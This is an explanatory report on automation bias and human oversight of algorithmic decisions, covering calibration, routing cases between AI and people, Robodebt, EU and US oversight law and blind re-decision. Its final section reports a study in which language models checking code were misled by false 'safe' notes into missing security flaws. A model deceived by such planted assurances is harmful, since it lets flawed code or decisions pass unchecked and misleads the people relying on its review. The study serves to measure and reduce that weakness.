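
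A clear explanation can only expose errors that are visible in what it shows. Anyone can see a line crossing a wall, but if a benefit is wrong because the applicant's husband left last week and nobody has updated the record, an explanation of the calculation will still look sensible.

### Warnings, training and planted errors

The easiest measure is to warn people that the aid makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings reduced how much of an AI's bias people adopted. But general notices may do little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial that, according to its title, found that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail.

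A notice that never changes doesn't help people decide which answer to doubt, and they soon stop noticing it. The warning in *AI Watchdog* appeared only when software detected manipulation, which may be why it worked. It changed what people chose but didn't make them better at noticing manipulation; 80% of all participants never reported any. A reviewer who depends on such warnings may therefore be no safer when the software misses something.

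Training can focus on a tool's known errors. If a tool often miscounts households after a divorce, a caseworker who has seen five examples knows where to look. This addresses a lack of knowledge, which probably explains why so few people in the greenhouse-gas experiment caught misapplied rules. It won't help with new kinds of error. In Skitka's flight simulation, training reduced errors of commission but not omission.

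Training could also cover work habits. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a study of 77 people who used a language model that gave plausible false information. The least reliant participants read the task carefully first, while the most reliant often skipped this step and copied whole paragraphs. Careful people may be both more likely to read the task first and less likely to rely on the model, so teaching everyone to read it first might help less than this difference suggests.

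An employer can also plant errors in ordinary work and tell staff afterwards whether they caught them. Airport security services do something similar when they insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. This is meant to keep people watching when real errors are rare. If a tool makes one mistake in 200 cases, a caseworker may go weeks without finding any and conclude that checking is pointless, but one planted error a week gives her a reason to continue.

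Planted errors also give a rough measure of how well people check. A caseworker who catches 12 of 20 scores 60%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. A fair test must include problems that the tool fails to flag, or it will measure only errors of commission. Staff may resent the tests as traps, particularly if managers use the scores to discipline them, and they may learn to recognise the artificial cases. The software must also prevent planted errors from affecting real applicants' payments.

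### Showing how sure the aid is

A display of uncertainty shows people which cases to check most carefully. Suppose a tool gets 90 of 100 cases right. It rates 80 cases as confident, and 2 of those are wrong. It rates the other 20 as uncertain, and 8 of those are wrong. A reviewer who sees only the overall accuracy has to read all 100 files to have a chance of finding all 10 errors. If she sees which cases are uncertain, she can read just those 20 files and have a chance of finding 8 errors, though she will probably miss the other 2.

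This depends on calibration, which means that the stated probabilities match what happens. For example, about 70% of the predictions that the tool gives a 70% chance should turn out to be correct. When the tool gives a high probability to a wrong prediction, it steers people away from the files they most need to read.

Experiments on showing users how confident a tool is have had mixed results. Ratings of each recommendation's likely accuracy helped the physicians in the follow-up to the Pakistani trial. In the experiment with meals, a line stating the AI's confidence did not produce significantly different results from an explanation alone. *Is That Clear?* cites a finding that people rely less on a language model that expresses uncertainty in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."). Relying less is an improvement only if people do so mainly when the model is wrong.

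### Dividing cases between the AI and people

If an aid's confidence shows when it is likely to be right, an organisation can also use that confidence to decide who handles each case. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, propose letting the AI decide the cases in which it is confident and sending uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction.

Deciding where to draw the line is difficult because people might ignore the AI, follow it blindly or stop making an effort, and a designer can't test every possible arrangement. Agarwal and colleagues avoid the need to test them all by using a sufficient statistic, a summary that holds everything needed to answer a particular question. To work out a class's average mark, for instance, a teacher needs only the total and the number of pupils. Here the summary is a curve, V(x), which gives the chance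 that a person classifies a statement correctly after the AI gives a probability x that it is true. The designer doesn't need to know whether people go wrong through laziness, distrust or overconfidence, because the curve already includes the effects of all three.

Following the AI means answering "true" when x is above 50% and "false" when it is below, which is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). So the rule is:

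let the AI decide if max(x, 1 − x) > V(x); otherwise send the case to a person

To estimate the curve, the researchers had 1,501 people each judge 30 statements based on Wikipedia, in July 2024. Participants saw a calibrated prediction from GPT-4o, could search the web and earned 35 cents for each right answer. Some points on the curve are:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy of following the AI | Accuracy of people who see the prediction | Who should decide |
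|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | Person |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

People did better than the AI when its prediction was between about 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. The curve of people's accuracy against the AI's prediction bends upwards at both ends, so people are more accurate on average if they see 30% for one statement and 70% for another than if they see 50% for both. The designer should therefore show the exact prediction.

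In September 2024 the researchers tested five arrangements on new participants, who judged 40 statements each. The figure for the AI alone comes from its own predictions.

| Who decides | What people see | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | No prediction | 68.9% |
| People | Exact prediction | 72.3% |
| People | One of three levels | 72.5% |
| AI | – | 73.3% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | No prediction | 74.7% |
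| AI if confident, otherwise people | Exact prediction | 74.9% |

The curve had predicted the accuracy of all five arrangements to within 1.6 percentage points. Dividing the cases worked best, but showing people the prediction on the uncertain ones added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. This makes sense because a prediction near 50% contains little information. Where people made every decision, three levels worked as well as exact figures, so a simple display may be enough. (The levels appeared as percentages, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to red, yellow and green lights.)

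Dividing the cases also reduced the average time people spent per statement from 45 seconds, when they judged every statement with the AI's help, to about 20 seconds, counting the statements the AI handled alone.

The participants' behaviour did not closely fit the usual picture of automation bias. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI put the chance at 50%. Yet they gave confident predictions too little weight, and would have done better by copying them. The main reason was overconfidence in what they had found out themselves. Of the statements they called definitely true, 16% were false. The researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, and correcting their neglect of the AI by 0.1. Telling such people that the AI is accurate would probably achieve little. By contrast, radiologists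 in an earlier study undervalued the AI but did not overvalue their own judgement.

People have less to add when the AI is more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues combined their 2024 curve with predictions from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. With web access, Sol alone was right on 86.4% of statements. Under the best division of statements between people and Sol, people would handle 13.9% and accuracy would rise to 86.7%. If people made every decision with Sol's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These are calculations, not results from a new experiment, and they assume people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

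A benefits office has good reasons not to copy this arrangement directly. The participants were laypeople checking facts, while a caseworker may know things about an applicant that the software doesn't, which would raise her curve and send more cases to her. The calculation also counts all mistakes equally, although wrongly refusing a disabled man's support is much worse than overpaying him by the same amount. Agarwal and colleagues' method can handle other goals, but someone has to choose them. In the cases the AI decides, the tool becomes a binding formula, and nobody is there to catch its confident mistakes.

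The method was also built for choices between fixed categories. A tool like Idaho's Medicaid spreadsheet produces a dollar amount, so an agency would first have to define a question such as "Is this budget too low?" and then collect enough checked cases to calibrate the answers.

### An illustration: one caseworker's screen

The screen described here is an illustration and has not been tested. A caseworker decides how much rent support each household receives. A tool calculates the amount from household size, income and rent, and she has the authority to change it. One applicant, Mr Hale, used to live with his sister and her son but now lives alone. The tool still uses his old household of three, so it calculates $410 a month instead of the correct $690.

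| Step | What the screen shows | What the caseworker records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The application, lease and payslips, but no amount | Household size, income and rent, as she reads them |
| 2 | A question: does anything important about this household not fit the form? | Yes or no, with a sentence if yes |
| 3 | The computed amount, with the tool's inputs beside hers and any differences in colour | Nothing yet |
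| 4 | How often auditors have corrected similar amounts | Accept or change, with a one-line reason either way |

She first decides the facts, without guessing the amount. She is better than the tool at reading a lease, but the tool is better at arithmetic, and her guess at the total would tell her little. When the amount appears in step 3, seeing "3" next to "1" makes the mistake obvious, much as the change of colour did in the mazes. If $410 had been at the top of the page from the start, she might have read the file looking for reasons it was right.

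Step 2 is meant to catch errors of omission. The coloured differences can reveal mistakes only in information the tool uses, so they would miss, for example, a medical need for a spare bedroom. Step 4 asks for a reason whether she accepts or changes the amount, because people reject fewer wrong answers when rejecting takes more work than accepting.

The software would save her entries, the computed amount, her final decision and the time of each. Once an auditor has established the right amount in each case, the agency can count how often she followed a wrong figure and how often she changed a right one. The agency would need her entries from step 1 to tell whether she had noticed, before she saw the $410, that Mr Hale lived alone.

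If the extra steps take four minutes, using them for 200 applications a month would take more than 13 hours. The agency could limit them to the 30 applications with the least certain estimates and 20 chosen at random from the rest, which would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. The random sample would give the agency a chance to find errors in estimates rated as highly certain. For the other 150 applications, the amount and its inputs would appear together immediately.

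The steps could still become routine. A tired caseworker might copy the household size from last year's file, and her entry would match the tool's error. Occasionally planting a file with an outdated household size would show whether this was happening.

Before adopting the screen, the agency could give it to a random half of its caseworkers for a few months and have auditors check a sample of decisions from both halves. The auditors would need to count both the correct amounts that caseworkers changed and the wrong amounts that they accepted. If the screen prevented two wrong payments in every hundred but led caseworkers to make three correct ones wrong, the agency would be less accurate than before.

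## Rules and routines that make human review work

A well-designed screen helps only if a person looks at it before the decision takes effect. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, from 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with tax records and demanded money back, usually without an official first checking whether they owed it.

### False debts from a correct average

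Australians on income support reported their earnings each fortnight, and high earnings reduced that fortnight's benefit. Tax records gave only a total from each employer. When that total didn't match the reported earnings, the department told the recipient to explain the difference online. If she didn't reply, or the department didn't accept her answer, software divided the total evenly among the fortnights and recalculated her benefit from the average.

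Suppose a woman earns nothing from July to December and claims a benefit. She then earns $26,000 from January to June, but her employer's record gives the whole tax year as her period of employment. The software treats her as having earned $1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that every dollar she earns above $200 a fortnight reduces the benefit by 50 cents.

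| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $0 | $2,000 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Correct cut in benefit | $0 | No benefit claimed |
| Cut based on the average | $400 | No benefit claimed |

The software claims back $400 for each of 13 fortnights, or $5,200, and may add a 10% penalty, although she owes nothing. Her average is correct for the year but doesn't match what she earned in any of the 26 fortnights. If her employer had recorded the right dates, the software would have assigned her $2,000 a fortnight from January and calculated no debt. But the right dates wouldn't have helped someone whose hours changed from week to week. Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for the public inquiry into the scheme, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes steady earnings all year. It works especially badly for students, because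 the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the Royal Commission that reported on the scheme in July 2023. According to the passages in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the department began with 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years. Compliance officers had already reviewed about 20,000 for each of those years by examining the file, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, requiring records from the employer. Holmes thought these reviews had probably found most of the overpayments already. If so, the cases left for the software were less likely to involve a real debt. The department still planned to handle most of them online with little or no staff involvement, because the promised savings depended on it. Recipients had to disprove the debts themselves, sometimes for periods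 five years earlier.

Officials had plenty of warning. In early 2015 the separate Department of Social Services said that the plan might need a change in the law, according to LSJ, a legal magazine. The proposal later sent to ministers did not mention averaging and promised no change in how income was assessed. Holmes concluded from the pilot that about 60% of the planned interventions could be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate. A whistleblower reported in January 2017 that staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated that year, the two departments misled his office.

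Little of this was automation bias. Staff who aren't allowed to check a result can't be blamed for failing to weigh it against other evidence, and Holmes found that senior officials cared mainly about how many reviews they completed and how much money they saved. In one episode, though, internal lawyers do appear to have over-trusted the output. They seem to have assumed that if averaging produced a debt, the recipient must have failed to report income, which meant treating the output as proof of the facts it was supposed to depend on.

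The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly $2,000 each, and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. It had expected to recover $1.7 billion over five years, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*. In November 2020 it settled a class action on the day the trial was due to start. The claimants later challenged that settlement because of evidence from the inquiry, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million. Holmes reported that a number of people with alleged debts had died by suicide, and that none of these deaths led either department to review the scheme as a whole.

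The government accepted all the inquiry's recommendations, some only in principle. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government promised only to consider a legal framework for automation and a body to audit automated decisions. The legal scholar Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that reforms since then protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

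### What the law requires of a reviewer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act names automation bias. It covers high-risk AI systems, which include many used to decide on public benefits, jobs and credit. Its text, which *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) reprints in part, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises the article, overseers must be able to:

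- understand what the system can and can't do
- remain alert to automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override the output
- stop the system

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the organisation using the system to assign human review to competent, trained people with enough authority. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, the Act generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

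*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* points out that Article 14 requires a person who is able to override the system, not just one who is present. But someone who can override a result may not notice that it is wrong. Even if a developer explains automation bias in the manual and supplies a large "reject" button, a caseworker with 80 files might still accept every result.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as deciding on benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Even with these duties in force, the Act might not have covered Robodebt, because it isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, such as dividing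 a sum by 26.

An older European law avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a definition of AI. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

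The word "solely" creates an obvious loophole, since an organisation can pay someone to click "approve". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person who does this without real judgement is part of the decision process but isn't overseeing it. Someone who monitors many automated decisions and steps in when needed may provide better protection, even though she takes no part in making most of them.

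In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA declined to reveal how it weighted the applicant's data, citing trade secrecy, and said that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The legal status of a score therefore depends partly on how people use it, and even an accurate score may fall under Article 22 if lenders almost always follow it.

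In Britain, an official's own decision can be open to legal challenge. Public officials with discretion must consider each case, and Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) argue in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* that uncritical reliance on a tool probably breaches this duty. They found that such challenges had not yet become a major concern in any of the six other countries whose law they examined, though they expect more litigation.

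Some American states have passed narrower rules. Since January 2025 California has barred health insurers from letting AI alone deny care as medically unnecessary, so a doctor or other qualified professional must decide. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, without relying solely on someone else's recommendation. California's privacy regulator has also defined human involvement in businesses' important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. The person must know how to interpret the output, must review it together with other relevant information, and must have authority to change the decision. From January 2027, a business without this involvement has to meet the state's requirements for automated decisions.

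The California definition is harder to meet with just a signature than a test based on the word "solely". To check compliance, an inspector would still need to know what the reviewer read and what she would have decided without the tool's output, and few organisations record either.

### Green's objection and the replies

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks oversight rules can make matters worse. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies. Some forbid decisions by software alone, some stress that officials may depart from the output, and others demand "meaningful" human input. He argues that the evidence suggests people can't do the oversight these policies assign to them, and that the promise of oversight makes faulty tools look acceptable.

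Suppose a city council is considering software that wrongly refuses one in ten eligible families. The council would probably reject the software if it made decisions alone, but agrees to buy it after the vendor promises that a caseworker will check every refusal. If she catches one mistake in six, five in six of the wrongly refused families still get nothing. The vendor can then say that its product only advises, and the council can say that a trained official made the decision, so the caseworker takes the blame for mistakes the council had reason to expect.

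Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show empirically that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review both, and the agency could adopt the tool only with democratic approval.

One reply is that people can sometimes oversee algorithms well. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County were less likely to follow miscalculated scores, and Idaho officials who reconsidered disability budgets raised 62% of them. These cases count against a general claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but not against Green's test, since an agency could submit results like these as evidence.

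*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a second reply by listing four conditions a reviewer needs: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A benefits caseworker meets them if she can change the amount, can find out whether it is wrong, is in a state to act on her own judgement, and wants to get the case right. On the whistleblower's account, Robodebt staff lacked at least the first two. The list helps explain why a review fails, but a reviewer can meet all four conditions and still miss most errors, so someone also has to measure how many she catches.

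A more serious problem is that the existing method may be worse than the tool. If caseworkers alone wrongly refuse 15% of eligible families, requiring years of proof before adopting software that wrongly refuses 10% leaves more families without help. An agency should therefore have to produce evidence about its current decisions too. Meehl's followers would insist on this, because agencies rarely had to test the old method.

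Robodebt also shows how prior approval can fail. Ministers approved it based on a proposal that Holmes found misleading, and officials went ahead despite the pilot's results. Green's scheme would need an outsider to see those results before the vote. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report* (2023) recommends a similar check for savings measures. Officials would have to document their assumptions and data sources and give them to the finance department for testing.

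Green's case for testing first is strong when a tool can take away someone's income. A pilot that compares a few hundred computed results with carefully checked ones costs little compared with $1.751 billion in cancelled debts. The same expense would be hard to justify for software that sorts incoming mail, where people notice most mistakes within a day and can easily fix them.

### Authority, time and reasons

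A reviewer needs the power to change the result. Idaho's hearing officers could see that a disability budget was too small but couldn't raise it. According to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), reviewers of some newer automated decisions in Australia can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. If the formula is wrong, running it again will repeat the error.

Giving reviewers more authority doesn't always improve decisions. Zerilli and his co-authors recommend barring people from changing a machine's output on tasks where the machine is clearly superior, because their changes will tend to make it worse. This is hard to reconcile with Article 14's power to override. One compromise is to let a caseworker correct any of the facts that go into a sum but not alter the sum itself.

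The authority to overrule a tool is of little use to reviewers who don't have time to examine each case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to read a medical file. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete.

Suppose it takes 12 minutes to check a benefit file properly, and an agency can pay for 50 hours of review. A reviewer told to check 1,000 files would have three minutes for each. She would do better to check 250 properly, mainly those where the tool's output is least certain. The agency would have to admit that nobody had reviewed the other 750, but that would be more honest than having her sign off on all 1,000 after rushed checks.

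The people affected can find mistakes that a reviewer can't, but only if they know how the agency reached its figure. Robodebt letters didn't explain the basis of the debt, as UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* notes, so recipients could hardly tell whether it was wrong. For a time the letters didn't even include a phone number, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The woman in the example could have seen the mistake without understanding any software if her letter had included one sentence: "We have assumed that you earned $1,000 every fortnight from July to June."

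Holmes recommended a clear path to review, plain-language explanations and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. A recipient needs an explanation of the few facts that determined her budget, while experts need the formula to find mistakes that affect thousands of people.

### Appeals and recalibration

Many people can't appeal without help, even when the letter is clear. Some Robodebt recipients had to produce payslips or bank statements before staff would review the debt. An officer with legal power to ask the employer could have obtained the same records far more easily. Making the agency collect the records again would help people who have lost their papers, are ill or don't read well. Others need an advocate, as Idaho's participants did. Holmes asked the government to consider the role of legal aid and community legal centres when it next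 set their funding.

A successful appeal normally corrects one case. Tribunal members set aside some Robodebt debts because averaging didn't prove them, but the department kept using averaging for everyone else. Holmes recommended that the agency look for tribunal decisions that raise wider questions and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal publish the significant ones. An agency could go further and, whenever an appeal exposes a mistake, search its files for other cases with the same mistake. If 40 people win appeals because the software used the wrong dates of employment, thousands who never appealed may have the same problem.

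Front-line staff often see a pattern before any tribunal does. Holmes proposed consulting them when designing a programme and giving them a way to report problems afterwards. This works only if managers will act on bad news, and the department lacked such managers. The minister's reports for 2016 described record numbers of reviews and savings but left out the staff's concerns.

Some tools become inaccurate over time even if no one makes a mistake. Suppose a formula sets housing support by assuming a rent of $900 a month, and rents rise by 5% a year. After four years the typical rent is about $1,094, which is $194 more than the formula assumes. If the agency recalibrated the formula every year, the shortfall would never be much more than $50.

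Recalibration needs a fixed date and a named person responsible for it, because a correction that costs money is easy to postpone. Idaho's school funding formula still uses its old special-education percentages, long after evaluators showed they were too low. An agency could publish the recalculated figure every year even if it can't afford to adopt it, so legislators would have to choose the shortfall openly.

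New data don't help if the method is wrong. Robodebt's averaging would have failed just as badly with last month's tax records. Recalibration can also preserve errors. If caseworkers accept too many of a tool's low figures and the agency then fits the next version to their decisions, the new tool will reproduce those low figures. To avoid this, the agency needs some decisions that the tool hasn't influenced.

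### Deciding a sample again without the tool

In blind re-decision, an official takes a random sample of cases and decides each one from the file, without seeing the tool's result or the first reviewer's decision. A third person then settles any disagreement. The official doesn't see the earlier results because people who see a recommendation first tend to agree with it more, as the veterinary radiologists did.

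Suppose a tool produces 1,000 results and reviewers change 20 of them. A manager might take this as evidence that the tool is 98% accurate. The agency then has officials re-decide 100 of the cases blind. They disagree with the tool's original result in 18, and a senior official sides with the tool in 6 of those, which leaves 12 errors. At that rate the tool made about 120 errors in the 1,000 results. Even if all 20 changes were right, the reviewers corrected only a sixth of them:

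20 / 120 ≈ 17%

A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. The usual 95% range for 12 errors in 100 runs from about 7% to 20%.

| | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 results | 70 | 120 | 198 |
| Largest share that 20 changes could have corrected | 29% | 17% | 10% |

Even on the most favourable of these figures, the reviewers missed more than two-thirds of the errors. The central estimate of a sixth is also an upper limit, because some of their 20 changes may have been mistakes. If only 15 were right, the reviewers would have left 105 errors and added 5 new ones, reducing the total from 120 to 110.

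The sample has to test the tool's original results. If officials re-decided the cases after review and found 12 errors in 100, about 120 errors would remain, besides the 20 that reviewers might have corrected. The tool would have made up to 140 errors, and the reviewers would have caught at most a seventh of them.

Blind re-decision misses errors when the official and the tool both overlook the same rule, so the true number could be higher than 120. Asking officials with different training to re-decide the cases, or contacting some of the people concerned, would catch some of the missed errors.

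A manager who sees these results would do better to look at what the 12 errors have in common than to order reviewers to change more cases, since changes made to fill a quota would mostly spoil correct results. If seven of the errors involve people who recently changed jobs, reviewers should spend more time on job changes, and the agency should find out why the tool handles them badly.

Re-deciding 100 cases at 12 minutes each takes 20 hours, plus time to settle disagreements. That is about a tenth of the time it would take to review all 1,000 properly. Green also wants agencies to track how often staff override an algorithm, but that rate is meaningful only with the blind sample.

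### Whether a second AI can do the checking

Using another AI system to check all 1,000 results would be cheaper than paying people. But a language model that is shown a tool's findings may defer to them much as a person does. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, preprint, October 2026) tested this on computer code. Liu and Gao gave language models pairs of functions, one with a security flaw and one with that flaw fixed by a programmer, and asked whether each was safe. The models also saw notes from a code-analysis tool. Some notes were true, while others contained errors that a careful reader could find by checking the code.

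Two kinds of false note had opposite effects. A false assurance claims that a missing safety check is present. A false alarm claims that a check is missing when it is there. These are the results for one model, deepseek-chat:

| Code and false note | Correct with true notes | Correct with the false note |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed code, false assurance | 75% | 64% |
| Fixed code, false alarm | 67% | 79% |

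The false alarm apparently led the model to look for the check, and finding it made the model more confident that the code was safe. The false assurance gave it a reason to stop looking. In its written answers, the model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

Liu and Gao then tested seven more models, having fixed their prediction in advance. They measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes about the same code:

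asymmetry = shift towards "safe" after false assurances − shift towards "vulnerable" after false alarms

The average was 0.16, with a 95% range of 0.10 to 0.24. Six of the seven models followed false assurances more than false alarms. The assurances significantly reduced the share of real flaws that four of them found, by 13 to 19 percentage points. The seventh model labeled almost everything vulnerable, so neither kind of note changed its answers much.

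Inability explains only part of this. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, though it also wrongly refuted 45% of the true warnings. Many of the model's errors, like many of those made by the students in the flight simulator, seem to have come from not checking available information.

Telling the model to be careful didn't reliably help. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy on flawed code from 64% to 82% in the first set of functions, but on new functions accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Checking every claim in a separate step and then showing the model which ones the code contradicted worked better. In a test on 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% and didn't lower it when the assurances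 were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

These results come from one kind of work, using false notes that the researchers wrote, and most of the models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. A model reading benefit files might behave differently. Still, an agency has good reason not to send a second AI a file marked "income verified" and ask whether it agrees. It could instead give the second AI the payslips without the first tool's result, as in a blind re-decision, and then compare the answers. Two models can still make the same mistake if they learned from similar data or receive the same wrong record.

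A second AI also can't replace the person the law requires, because Article 14 refers to oversight by "natural persons" and the American rules call for a human decision. It could help choose which files that person reads. Before relying on it, the agency could test it on the sample of 100 cases and count how many of the 12 errors it finds and how many of the 88 correct results it disputes.
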